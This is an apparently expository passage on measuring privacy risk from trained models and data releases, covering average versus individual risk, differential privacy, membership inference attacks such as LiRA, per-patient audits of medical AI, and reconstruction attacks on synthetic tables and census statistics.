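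If a hospital trains a model on a million people's records and an attacker's average success rate is 0.1%, the attacker could recover 1,000 people's records with certainty, or 10,000 people's records with a probability of 10% each. The average therefore doesn't rule out certain recovery for any one person. To guarantee from the average alone that everyone's risk is below 1%, the hospital would have to show that the average is below 1% divided by a million, or one in 100 million. A test on a few thousand records could not establish a number that small.

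The hospital can get a tighter bound if it knows that nobody's risk is below some baseline b. The share of people with a risk of t or more is then at most (a − b)/(t − b). In Berg's hospital, the simple bound allows for up to 10 people who are certain to be victims, while the bound with the baseline allows for only one, but neither can be used to identify them.

A low average improvement over the baseline can hide large gains against some people, because seeing a model often makes an attacker's guesses about others worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Without the model, the best strategy is to call everyone healthy, which is right 90% of the time but wrong about every ill patient. Now suppose the hospital releases a model that flags 200 patients, including all 100 who are ill. An attacker who calls every flagged patient ill is right about all 100 ill patients and wrong about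 100 healthy ones, so the success rate is still 90%. No attacker can do better with these flags, since a flagged patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. The average improvement is therefore zero, even though the attacker now guesses correctly about every ill patient.

*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (2024) uses an average advantage of this kind and describes it as a coarse measure. It gives a sense of the risk to an average individual but doesn't capture unlikely events in which a lot of information leaks.

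### A fixed victim and a lottery

Two data releases can have the same average risk of exposure but very different risks for individual people. Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 patients. One always publishes the record of a patient named Berg, and the other publishes the record of a patient drawn at random. The average risk of exposure is 1 in 10,000 at both, but Berg's risk at the first hospital is 100%.

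Before the release, Berg's risk is 100% at the first hospital and 0.01% at the second. Because the second hospital draws at random, each of its patients can truthfully say that their own risk is tiny without knowing anything about themselves. But after either release, one person's record is public. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork makes this objection to publishing a small random sample of a database. Any one person is unlikely to be in the sample, but if being in it has terrible consequences, "some individual suffers horribly" every time a sample is published.

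If both hospitals repeat the release daily for a year, the first still exposes only Berg. The second exposes about 358 different people, and each of its patients has a 3.6% risk over the year, although the risk per release is still 0.01%.

Whether the lottery is acceptable is partly a social question. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) discuss the view that a method is good enough if it compromises "just a few" people. They see some merit in this view, since society may weigh a few exposures against the benefits of a study, and they note that publishing randomly chosen rows of a single data set meets this standard. But they warn that the exposed few may be outliers, who may need privacy most. That warning applies when the victim is fixed, not when a fair lottery chooses who is exposed.

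Ordinary training falls between the two, because whether a record leaves a trace depends partly on chance and partly on how unusual the record is. A developer can't tell where a given training method falls from the average success rate or a single released model, and has to train repeatedly and check whether the same people are exposed each time.

### Why the highest individual rate is not enough

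Reporting the highest individual success rate instead of the average does not by itself measure the risk a model creates. Suppose an attacker ignores the model and always outputs the same record, "Berg, born 1961, diabetic". If that is Berg's true record, the attacker's success rate against Berg is 100%. There is an attacker like this for every person, so the highest rate over all people and all attackers is 100% for every model, including one trained on no data.

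Reconstruction robustness avoids this by choosing the target at random, so an attack that always guesses Berg succeeds only once in 10,000 tries. But the success rate is then an average over people again.

Another measure subtracts what the attacker could do before seeing the model. A constant guess then scores zero, since it is equally accurate before and after. But this measure also counts learning general facts as a breach of privacy. In Dwork's example, an attacker knows only that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals the average heights of different groups, the attacker learns Turing's height, even if Turing isn't in the database. Dwork and Roth describe a study which shows that smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums. The insurer would have learned the same thing about the smoker if the smoker had stayed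 out of the study.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) therefore recommends a different comparison. It sets what an attacker can learn about someone from a release against what the attacker could have learned from it if the organisation had removed that person's information beforehand. Applied to reconstruction, this gives the effect of inclusion:

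effect of inclusion = P[attack recovers the person's record, if the training data include it] − P[the same attack recovers it, if they do not]

The table applies this to the cases above. For the two releases, it assumes that an attacker who doesn't see a person's record published guesses and is right 0.1% of the time, and that the first hospital publishes nothing if Berg isn't in its data.

| Case | Success with the record included | Success without it | Effect of inclusion |
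|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker always guesses Berg's record | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Attacker works out Turing's height from group averages | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Hospital always publishes Berg's record | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9 points |
| Hospital publishes one of 10,000 records at random | 0.11% | 0.1% | 0.01 points |

The maximum becomes useful once the second column is subtracted. The effect of inclusion must still be considered separately for each person, because its average has the same weakness as the average success rate. At the first hospital, the average effect over the 10,000 patients is also 0.01 points. The quantity to bound is therefore the largest effect of inclusion over all people and all attackers.

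Two probabilities can differ by a small amount and still have a large ratio. The chance that the lottery publishes Berg's record is 1 in 10,000 if Berg is included and zero otherwise. The strictest form of differential privacy limits the ratio, so it forbids the lottery altogether. People can also be harmed when including their data has no effect. The smoker still pays more, and Turing's height is still known. Bounding the effect of inclusion protects people from the consequences of contributing their data, but not from what others can learn without it.

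### When the average is someone's risk

A defender of averages can reply that an individual success rate is an average too. In any one release, the attacker either recovers Berg's record or doesn't. A 30% risk for Berg only makes sense as a rate over a class of cases, such as repeated training runs or patients similar to Berg, and it isn't obvious why a narrow class should be more correct than the class of all patients. Suppose Berg is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 patients. Berg then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the patient whose record the attacker always recovers, and otherwise has a risk of 0.1%. Berg's total risk is about 0.11%, the same as the average.

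The average is accurate, and it is the right number for some decisions. A regulator choosing between two methods before anyone has contributed data may reasonably prefer the one that will expose fewer people. *Information-theoretic metrics for Local Differential Privacy protocols* (2019) argues for average-case measures as a supplement to worst-case guarantees when users add noise to their data before sending it. Some leakage is inevitable in that setting, so it is useful to know how much privacy a typical user loses.

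The reply holds for Berg only as long as neither Berg nor the attacker can tell Berg apart from the other patients. The lottery meets this condition because nobody knows the result of the draw in advance. The condition fails if Berg's record can be reconstructed because Berg is the only patient with a rare disease. Berg and the hospital know about the disease, and an attacker who chose Berg as a target, rather than picking a patient at random, may know about it too. Given that information, Berg's risk is 100%. The 0.11% figure is the risk estimated without it.

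There is also a principled way to choose the class, which is to keep the actual training data fixed. A hospital's training data are already set by the time it releases a model, so averaging over other data sets it might have had does not measure the risk its patients face. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, measured how much this matters for membership inference. In the usual test, the evaluator draws many data sets from a larger pool, adds the target's record to half of them, trains a model on each, and checks how well an attack can tell the two groups of models apart. In their alternative, the evaluator always uses the actual data set, replaces the target's record in half of the runs, and otherwise varies only the random seed.

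They tried both tests on 1,000 records from Adult, a standard data set with one row per person, using Synthpop, which generates artificial records resembling real ones. They counted a record as high-risk if the attack's score was above 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the records that were high-risk in the actual data set, the usual test classified 94% as low-risk. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the figure was 40%. They attribute this to averaging over samples. A record may be an outlier in one sample but not in another, so the average mixes cases where it stands out with cases where it doesn't.

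The defender can ask why Guépin and colleagues didn't fix the random seed too. They concede that without any randomness the test would only return a yes or a no. But the seed also differs from the things they did fix, because the developer can keep it secret from everyone. Aerni and colleagues note that differential privacy makes the same distinction. Its probabilities cover the random choices made in training (and any made by the attacker), and its guarantee has to hold for every data set and every target. An individual success rate defined this way is still an average, but only over things that neither the person nor the attacker can know.

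### Definitions that assume typical data

Some researchers have tried to relax differential privacy by assuming that the data come from a known distribution. The randomness in other people's records then helps to hide each person, so the developer can add less noise. In ordinary statistics, a distributional assumption is about how nature produces the data. Steinke and Ullman (2020) point out in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* that in a definition of privacy, it is also an assumption about what the attacker knows. If the assumption is wrong, any resulting leak cannot be corrected later the way a statistical error can.

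Suppose someone calculates the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19 and gets more than a billion dollars. That average reveals that Jeff Bezos is in the group and therefore tested positive. If wealth followed a normal distribution, one person would barely affect the average, and very little noise would be enough to hide anyone's test result.

Privacy can fail even if the assumption about the data is correct. In a second example, each person has many features and one secret, each set to +1 or −1 by an independent coin flip. The analyst chooses a weight for each feature. For each person, the system multiplies the features by their weights, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the person's secret. It then adds up these values over everyone and publishes the total plus noise.

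Take 100 people with 10,000 features each. If the analyst picks weights of +1 and −1 without knowing the data, one person typically changes the total by about 100, so an average-case definition requires noise of roughly that size. Now suppose the attacker already knows one person's features and uses them as the weights:

1. Each of the target's features multiplied by its weight gives +1, because the two are equal. The sum is 10,000.
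2. The target therefore contributes +10,000 or −10,000, depending on the secret.
3. The other 99 people's contributions mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 1,000 in either direction.
4. The sign of the total gives away the secret, and noise of around 100 can't hide it.

Here the data matched the assumed distribution perfectly. The mistake was to assume the attacker knew nothing beyond that distribution. Noise scaled to the worst case, which is 10,000 here, would have defeated the attack. Steinke and Ullman add that the attacker doesn't need to know the features exactly. For genetic data, a relative's record might be enough.

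Average-case guarantees also fail when an attacker combines several releases. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes an employer who learns from the company's health insurer that 417 employees have a certain condition. The day before a new employee joined, the answer was 416. Either answer alone reveals almost nothing about any one employee, but the employer has both and so knows that the new employee has the condition.

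Two systems that are safe separately can reveal everyone's data when used together. Suppose 10,000 people each have a random secret bit. One system publishes a noisy copy in which each bit is correct with probability 55%. The other asks the user to guess all the bits and releases the true data if more than 52.5% of the guesses are right. A user with no information would pass less than once in a million tries, so on average the second system is extremely safe. But a user who submits the noisy copy passes almost every time and receives everyone's data.

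The problem persists in recent average-case definitions such as PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy. A procedure meets this definition if no attacker who knows the procedure and the distribution of the data can succeed at a chosen task with more than a stated probability (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025, *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*). A developer can estimate the necessary noise by running the procedure on many sampled data sets, without a worst-case analysis, and often needs much less noise than for differential privacy.

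The existing methods bound the attacker's success through mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the data on average. Suppose a procedure publishes a hospital's whole patient table if it includes someone with a certain very rare disease, and otherwise publishes nothing. If one table in a million includes such a patient, and a table holds 200,000 random bits, the average leak is only about 0.2 bits. But a hospital that has such a patient always exposes the records of all its patients.

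Repeated releases also remain difficult to protect. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies the definition to models that produce their output step by step. It points out that noise based on the attacker's initial knowledge protects only against someone who has seen no outputs yet. A rational attacker learns from each output, so the noise at each step has to account for what earlier outputs revealed.

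Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to analyse accuracy, but leaving them out of the privacy guarantee. A developer can then promise privacy for any data set and accurate results for data that look as expected. If the data are unusual, the results get worse, but the guarantee to each person still holds.

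## Measurements of risk person by person

Protecting everyone usually makes a model less accurate, so a developer may ask whether ordinary models expose people unevenly enough to justify the loss. Berg's hospital and the name-and-shame procedure are invented cases, so they can't answer this question. To answer it, researchers have to attack many trained models and measure each person's risk separately. They have now done this for photographs, census records and hospital patients.

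Most of this evidence concerns membership inference, but it bears on reconstruction too. Suppose an attack recovers Berg's record 60% of the time when the training data include it and 1% of the time when they don't. Someone who already holds the record can run the same attack and conclude that Berg is in the data whenever the output matches the record. This is a membership attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%. So if the best possible membership attack on Berg has a true-positive rate of only 2% at that false-positive rate, no reconstruction attack can raise Berg's risk from 1% to more than 2%. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, accordingly describe membership inference as an upper bound on reconstruction.

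An attacker who can reliably detect someone's membership can't necessarily reconstruct their record. The name-and-shame procedure, for example, reveals its target's membership with certainty but nothing else in the record. Reliable detection shows that the model has kept a trace of the record, and without such a trace, including the record can't help anyone reconstruct it. But the trace may contain too little information for reconstruction. The ceiling depends on the best possible membership attack, so one failed attack on Berg doesn't establish it.

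### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership attack uses the loss, which is the model's error on a record. Training reduces the error on training records, so the attacker guesses that any record with a low loss was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On an equal mix of training images and other images, the attack was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be training images. Its advantage came from images with a high loss, which it correctly classified as not in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images.

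The loss attack fails because some images are easier than others. A classifier is confident about a plain picture of a horse whether or not it trained on that picture. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by working out what to expect for each record:

1. The attacker gathers data from the same kind of source and trains many models like the target model on random samples of it. Some of these shadow models train on the record in question and some don't.
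2. For each shadow model, the attacker computes a score from the model's confidence in the record's correct label. This gives one group of scores with the record included and one without it.
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group, which takes only a mean and a spread for each.
4. The attacker computes the real model's score on the record and divides the height of the "included" curve at that point by the height of the "excluded" curve. A large ratio means the record was probably in the training data.

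For example, suppose every curve has a spread of 1. For an odd photograph, the average score is 4 with the photograph included and 0 without it. If the real model scores 3, the ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an ordinary photograph, the averages are 4 and 3.9, and the same score of 3 gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. The loss attack would treat the two photographs alike because both score 3.

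The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, implies that a test using the full likelihood ratio identifies at least as many members as any other test with the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, because it reduces the whole model to one score and assumes that the scores follow bell curves. Its results are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could learn.

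Carlini and colleagues also argued for the measure from the last section, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first is very dangerous and the second is practically useless. By the measure they recommended, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

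That measure pools everyone's records, but the attack fits a separate pair of curves to each record, and later researchers used the attack to score records one at a time.

### Scoring each photograph separately

Estimating one record's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of models, because the attack should wrongly flag the record in only one in a thousand of the models trained without it. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and set a separate threshold for each image.

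Across all images, the attack identified 4% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the most vulnerable image, it succeeded 99.9% of the time. Risk fell quickly down the ranking, with a true-positive rate of 63% across the 500 most vulnerable images, so near-certain exposure is confined to a small part of the collection. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land, an aeroplane without wings).

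Few evaluators can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues developed a method that needs far fewer. They planted 500 canaries, records designed to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones, and measured the attack on those alone. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels worked well as canaries, and 64 models gave nearly the same result as the full experiment had given for the most vulnerable image.

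They then used canaries to test five defences that offer no formal guarantee, tuning each to keep at least 88% accuracy and adapting the attacks and canaries to it. The true-positive rate was from 2 to more than 50 times as high on the canaries as on randomly chosen images. One defence trains a model on the real images, uses it to produce synthetic images, and trains a second model on the synthetic images only. This defence was among the most private of the five in the pooled test, but it came second to last on mislabelled canaries, where the attack identified 72.2% of the training records. Developers who release only the second model might overlook this risk because that model was never trained on a real photograph.

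These canary scores show how vulnerable the most unusual records can be, but not how many real records are that vulnerable. The evaluators chose wrong labels because models have to memorise them. The 99.9% figure, by contrast, comes from an image that was already in CIFAR-10.

### One record against one released model

The scores for single images still average over random halves of the collection. The test by Guépin and colleagues described in the last section keeps the training data fixed. On average, it gives nearly the same results as the usual test. For 500 census records and the Synthpop generator, the mean attack score was 0.601 with the actual data set and 0.600 with freshly drawn data sets.

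The usual score was off by more than 0.1 for 15% of the 1,000 records in the data set, and by up to 0.26, on a scale that in practice runs from 0.5 to 1. Random noise explains little of this difference, because Guépin and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each test of a record, which reduced the random error to about 0.01.

The usual test missed the smallest share of high-risk records for the photograph classifier and all of them for a small classifier trained on census records. Guépin and colleagues suspect that a record that stands out in a large data set usually still stands out when the sample is redrawn, which would explain why the test did best on the photographs. They lacked the computing power to check this.

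Guépin and colleagues also told the attacker everything about the actual training set except whether it contained the target. The mean score for the 500 census records rose from 0.601 to 0.792. In the usual test, the corresponding attacker knew every data set used in the evaluation but improved only from 0.600 to 0.636, so an evaluator using that test would conclude that such knowledge hardly matters. They concede that few real attackers know so much, but they expect that partial knowledge of a data set could help too.

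### Patients in seven clinical data sets

The largest body of evidence about people comes from medicine. *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) audited diagnostic models patient by patient, using seven data sets of medical images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. One held 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest radiographs, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

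The attack follows the same logic as LiRA. A model is usually more confident about a record it was trained on, so the attacker compares the model's predicted probability for the record with that of a model not trained on it. In the Technical University of Munich's account of the work, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), co-author Georg Kaissis says the attacker needs access to the model, perhaps through a hospital network; a copy of the person's record, perhaps from a cyberattack; and computers running models based on similar data.

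Membership in the training data reveals most when everyone in it shares a condition, as at the cancer clinic in the first section. Ben Glocker, another co-author, gave a less obvious example to Ntumba, who reported on the study for Imperial College London. He described a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Learning that a stolen blood test was in the training data would reveal that the patient had cancer, even though the test alone doesn't.

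Previous audits had mostly pooled all records. Patients often contribute several similar records, and Knolle and colleagues measured how well the attacks worked against each patient. Across the data sets, the attacks were nearly perfect against some patients even where the pooled result was not much better than random guessing. They did not work at all on a large part of the data. These results on real patients are close to the dangerous hypothetical attack that Carlini and colleagues had described.

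Patients from under-represented groups were more likely to be exposed. Knolle and colleagues compared patients by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex and imaging protocol (how the hospital took the scan). Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) gives as examples people with rare diseases, people from a minority racial group and people of the less common gender in a data set. A patient with a common illness can still have a rare record if the radiographer used an unusual setting.

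Knolle told Physics World that minority patients tend to be over-represented in the top percentile of risk. Most minority patients can still be outside that percentile. If a group makes up 500 of 10,000 patients and 15 of the 100 most exposed, its members are three times as likely as the average patient to be among those 100, but 485 of the 500 are not. A hospital can therefore use group membership to see who bears more of the risk, but not to decide which patients to protect.

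The number of highly exposed patients also rose substantially with model capacity. Developers often enlarge a model to improve its accuracy, which may expose more patients, and a pooled score near chance may not reflect the increase.

These results all concern membership inference. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether other attacks follow the same uneven pattern, and their results don't show that anyone could reconstruct a patient's radiograph.

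### Traces in a patient's later records

A follow-up from September 2026, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), measured how much including a patient in the training data changes a model's predictions about that patient. For each of four data sets, the researchers trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given patient's history and about 100 had not. They then compared the two groups' predictions, both on those earlier records and on later records of the same patients that no model had trained on.

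For a random forest, a common type of model for tables of clinical data, inclusion significantly changed the predictions for 93.53% of the training records and 2.25% of the later records (1,469 of 65,402). When the researchers divided the models into two groups at random instead, they found no significant differences. For logistic regression, a much simpler method, inclusion significantly changed the predictions for 0.77% of the training records and 0.04% of the later records.

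Most of the changes in predictions for later records were small, but across the four data sets, inclusion in the training data moved the predicted probability of a condition by more than 70 percentage points for a few records. In a collection of electrocardiograms, the researchers detected effects on records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

These results suggest that an attacker might be able to use a patient's recent scan to learn that an old one was in the training data. Patients could also be harmed without an attacker, because the models were significantly worse at detecting some new conditions in patients whose healthier past records they had trained on. The number of missed diagnoses in the simulation was modest, and Knolle and colleagues had deliberately selected for new conditions, so the result shows that the effect exists but not how often it would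 occur in a clinic.

### Reconstruction from artificial records

There is much less person-by-person evidence for reconstruction itself. *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) is the broadest study, comparing fourteen attacks on thirteen methods of producing artificial or altered tables, using five data sets. Organisations often publish such a table in place of the real one. The attacker sees the published table, knows a few facts about a target, such as age, sex and education, and tries to fill in the rest of the target's record.

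Golob and colleagues ran each attack on people in the training data and on others from the same population. The gap between the two scores measures memorisation, which is what the release reveals because a person's record was included, beyond what it would reveal about anyone like them. The table gives results for 1,000 census records, where the attacker guesses whether a person's income is high or low. The score gives extra credit for rare values, so always guessing the more common answer scores 50.

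| Method of release | Score, people in the data | Score, people outside it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (a diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST (differentially private, ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

Cell suppression publishes real records after blanking some of their values, so it isn't surprising that an attacker can read records back. TabDDPM is more worrying because all its records are artificial. Attacks on TabDDPM and Synthpop did equally well against people outside the data, but attacks on TabDDPM did much better against people in the data. The gap in attack success between the two groups was eight times as large for TabDDPM as for Synthpop. With most of the other generators, what attackers recovered came almost entirely from patterns in the population.

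The gap is itself an average over people. Synthpop's gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but Guépin and colleagues, using Synthpop on the same number of records from the same census collection, found individual records with membership scores above 0.8. Both results can be true, because a few people could have large gaps even if the average is small, and because a record can leave a detectable trace without revealing anyone's income.

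Golob and colleagues also found that who bore the risk depended on the method. The diffusion model concentrated it on atypical, demographically rare records, while differential privacy spread it evenly. Under cell suppression, people in the majority were more exposed, which makes sense because the method removes details that few people share and publishes common combinations unchanged.

A larger data set also raised the attack score for one method and lowered it for another. When the team increased a health data set from 1,000 to 100,000 records, the score of one attack on cell suppression rose from 58.6 to 87.1, because more combinations became common enough to publish. For the diffusion model, the score fell from 75.1 to 47.7. Rare people are therefore not always the most exposed.

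Golob and colleagues also tested how well membership scores predict reconstruction for the same person. They turned each reconstruction attack into a membership attack by treating accurate reconstruction of a record as a sign that the record was in the data, then compared it with standard membership attacks based on distance. The two approaches ranked the release methods almost identically but gave conflicting signals for about a third of the records. The ceiling described earlier still holds because it applies to the best possible membership attack, not to the particular attacks tested here. But an auditor can't take a person's low score on one membership attack as evidence that their record is safe from reconstruction.

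Many organisations assess privacy by measuring distances between records instead of running attacks. They compare the distance from each artificial record to its nearest training record with the same distance for real records kept out of training. If the artificial records are no closer, they treat the release as private. A typical version of this test uses only the fifth percentile of the distances. Among 1,000 artificial records, one exact copy of a patient's record hardly moves that percentile, so the release can pass.

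Yao and colleagues tested this check on more than 10,000 artificial data sets from nine combinations of data and generator. In seven of the nine, every data set passed, even when they added two related tests. But in most combinations their membership attacks found clear leakage for a large share of the 100 outliers they targeted, with scores above 0.8 for some. For one generator they attacked every record, and 20% of the training records scored 0.6 or higher even though the data sets had passed the check.

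### Books

Extraction of whole works from language models is similarly uneven. In the experiments described in the first section, Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of one novel but little of most other books. An author could not learn from an average over all the books how much of their own book someone could extract, and the average would depend on which books the team chose. The novel may have been more exposed because it is famous, since popular books are often copied and quoted on the web.

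### Why some records are more exposed

Rarity can't be the whole explanation if popular books and boats on land are both exposed. Exposure depends on how much the content of one record, or of one person's records, affects the model's behaviour. As explained in the first section, an unusual record can have a detectable effect on the model, while one of many similar records has almost none. Exact repetition also increases the effect, because the model is trained on the same content repeatedly.

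Feldman offered a reason why accurate models memorise rare records. Many real data sets have a long tail, meaning that many records belong to types that occur only once or twice. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, and 100 of them each have a different rare condition. If future patients resemble the current ones, 1% of them will have one of these conditions. A model that treats the single cases as noise will get that 1% wrong, while a model that fits each case may get many of them right. Since the hospital has only one example of each condition, the extra accuracy on each condition has to come from one person's record. Aerni and colleagues summarise Feldman's theorem as a proof that the best possible accuracy on such data requires memorising some labels.

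The argument also explains why models memorise mislabelled photographs. When a strange example appears only once in the training data, a training algorithm can't distinguish a genuine rarity from a mistake. A model that fits strange examples to get the rarities right therefore memorises the mistakes too, with no benefit.

The theorem only partly justifies memorisation. It concerns labels, and a model could learn that one unusual pattern of test results goes with one diagnosis without keeping enough to rebuild the patient's record. It also concerns the best achievable accuracy, and a developer can accept lower accuracy. Aerni and colleagues found some support for the trade-off on CIFAR-10. Training with noise protected the canaries fairly well at 91% accuracy, but not when they raised accuracy to about 92%.

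How rare a record is depends on the rest of the training data. Aerni and colleagues point out that if they had used many pictures of boats on land as canaries, the model would have learned the pattern and each picture would have been less exposed. A patient whose record would be safe in a large hospital's data may therefore be exposed in a small clinic's.

Repetition can defeat a defence that protects records one at a time. SELENA, one of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues tested, splits the training data into overlapping parts and trains a separate model on each. It then trains the released model to copy, for each image, the answers of the models that did not train on that image. Its designers proved that this leaks nothing about an image's membership to an attacker who queries only that image. But if the data contain two copies of a picture, one with the right label and one with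 a wrong label, some of the models that answer for the correctly labelled copy have trained on the mislabelled one and pass on its wrong label. The attack identified 13.8% of the mislabelled canaries when they had no copy, and 52.7% when a copy was in the training data half of the time. The attack needs the copy to succeed, and when Aerni and colleagues always included it, the attack was nearly perfect.

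Testing records one at a time can understate the risk to a person who has several. Suppose a patient has ten nearly identical scans in the training data. Removing any one of them may barely change the model, because the other nine contain almost the same information, so each scan may appear safe. Removing all ten might change the model considerably. An attacker can also combine evidence from several records. If each of four scans gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which is weak evidence, and the four are independent, the combined ratio is 81. Scans of one patient are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller, but the combined evidence can still give a confident answer when each scan alone is inconclusive.

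In their follow-up, Knolle and colleagues trained models on electrocardiograms with differential privacy that protected single records. At ε = 1, the strictest setting they tried, including a patient in the training data still significantly changed many predictions about that patient's later records. In another version, they kept only each patient's most recent training record, so that protecting one record meant protecting one patient. In one collection, at most two later records showed an effect at any setting, even at ε = 1,000, and in a larger collection none did. Discarding the other records also made the models less accurate.

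## Whether the attacker can tell which reconstructions are correct

These measurements come from checking every guess against the training data, which an attacker usually can't do. A correct guess is of little use to an attacker who has no reason to believe it, and even an attacker who believes it may not be able to identify the person it describes.

Suppose two attackers each try to recover the records of 10,000 patients, and each gets 10 right, an average success rate of 0.1%. The first submits a guess for every patient and cannot tell which are correct. The second submits only 12 guesses. Precision, the share of an attacker's submitted guesses that are correct, is 0.1% for the first attacker and 83% for the second. A blackmailer could act on the second attacker's guesses but not on the first's, because almost all of those are wrong. The difference may also matter in law, where a regulator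 has discussed an attacker who infers salaries but cannot tell which ones are correct.

An attacker who knows that a reconstructed record is correct may still not know whose it is. For example, the attacker may be certain that a data set includes a 46-year-old man with a rare disease, but can identify him only by linking the record to another source, such as a marketing list.

### Measuring precision and recall together

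Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, objects that recent measures of attribute inference report only accuracy over all targets, which hides attacks that work very well on a few people. In a well-known attack on Netflix data, the researchers were highly confident about only 2 of 50 people. Another attack, on data from online courses, produced 3 high-confidence identifications among 135 targets.

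Francis attaches a confidence score to each guess. The evaluator picks a threshold, and the attacker abstains when the score falls below it. Precision is the share of the remaining guesses that are correct. Recall, as Francis defines it, is the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a guess, right or wrong. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so the evaluator tries several thresholds.

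To compare attacks, the evaluator needs one number. The usual way of combining precision and recall, the F1 score, gives the same result to an attacker who is always right about 10% of people and one who guesses about everyone and is right 10% of the time. Francis considers this clearly wrong, and uses a different formula:

score = P × (1 − (log R / log R_min)³)

P is precision, R is recall, and R_min is the recall at which precision stops counting, set here to 1 in 10,000. The attacker who made 12 guesses has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.0012, and so scores 0.51. The attacker who guessed about everyone scores 0.001.

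The evaluator then scores a baseline, the best prediction anyone could make from the original data without the target's record. The final result measures how far the attack gets from the baseline towards a perfect score of 1. In experiments on moderately anonymised tables, this method found a risk in more than 25% of attacks where the older approach had found none.

The score arguably gives recall too much weight. If the baseline scores 0.1, the attacker with 12 guesses gets 45% of the way from there to a perfect score, and Francis regards anything below 50% as safe to release, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to bother with an attack that works on about one person in a thousand. That may be true if each attempt takes a lot of effort or money, but an attacker who can automate the attack loses little by running it on everybody. Recall is also an average over people, so a low recall does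 not protect the ten patients whose records the attacker has recovered.

### The dispute over the 2010 US census

Researchers have debated this question most fully for census tables, not trained models. The problem is similar because in both cases an organisation publishes numbers computed from private records and an attacker works backwards from them.

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census. Many were for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Before computing the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records between areas to protect unusual people. It treated the swapped file as confidential.

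In 2019, John Abowd of the Bureau reported that an internal attack could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population and identify 17%. Francis recounts that two critics, Ruggles and Van Riper, achieved similar reconstruction quality by assigning attributes at random from national statistics. The Bureau also reported how well its attack inferred race and ethnicity when the attacker knew a person's age, sex and address, but Francis found in 2022 that an attacker could do better by assuming that everyone belonged to the majority group on their block. The average figures were therefore not evidence that the tables exposed anyone. They also did not show whether an attacker could pick out particular records that were correct because of the tables rather than by luck.

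### Ranking the guesses

Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, proposed a way to do this:

1. Start from a random table of people and adjust it until its statistics are as close as possible to the published ones.
2. Repeat this 100 times with fresh randomness, which gives 100 different tables.
3. Rank each distinct row by how often it appears across all the tables.

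The published statistics rule out many possible tables, so a row that appears in many reconstructions is probably in the real table. Ranking rows by how often they appear would be exactly right if each run drew a table at random from those the attacker should consider plausible given the statistics. Dick and colleagues concede that this assumption is generally unrealistic and offer it only as intuition.

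The researchers tested the attack on artificial census records released by the Census Bureau, which they treated as the true data. In one test they chose a census tract (a few thousand people) from each state and ignored which block each person lived in. They looked at the highest-ranked rows, down to a rank of half the number of distinct rows, and on average more than 90% of these were in the data. The attack was more accurate than guesses based on the populations of the country, the state and the county. It was less accurate than guesses based on the other half of the same tract's records, but more accurate once it also started from those records.

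Dick and colleagues admit that their ranking is not calibrated. The attacker knows that row 5 is more likely to be right than row 500, but not whether row 5 has a 99% or a 60% chance of being right. The researchers could calculate the 90% figure only because they had the true data. An attacker can use the ranking to decide which rows to check first, but needs some other source to check them.

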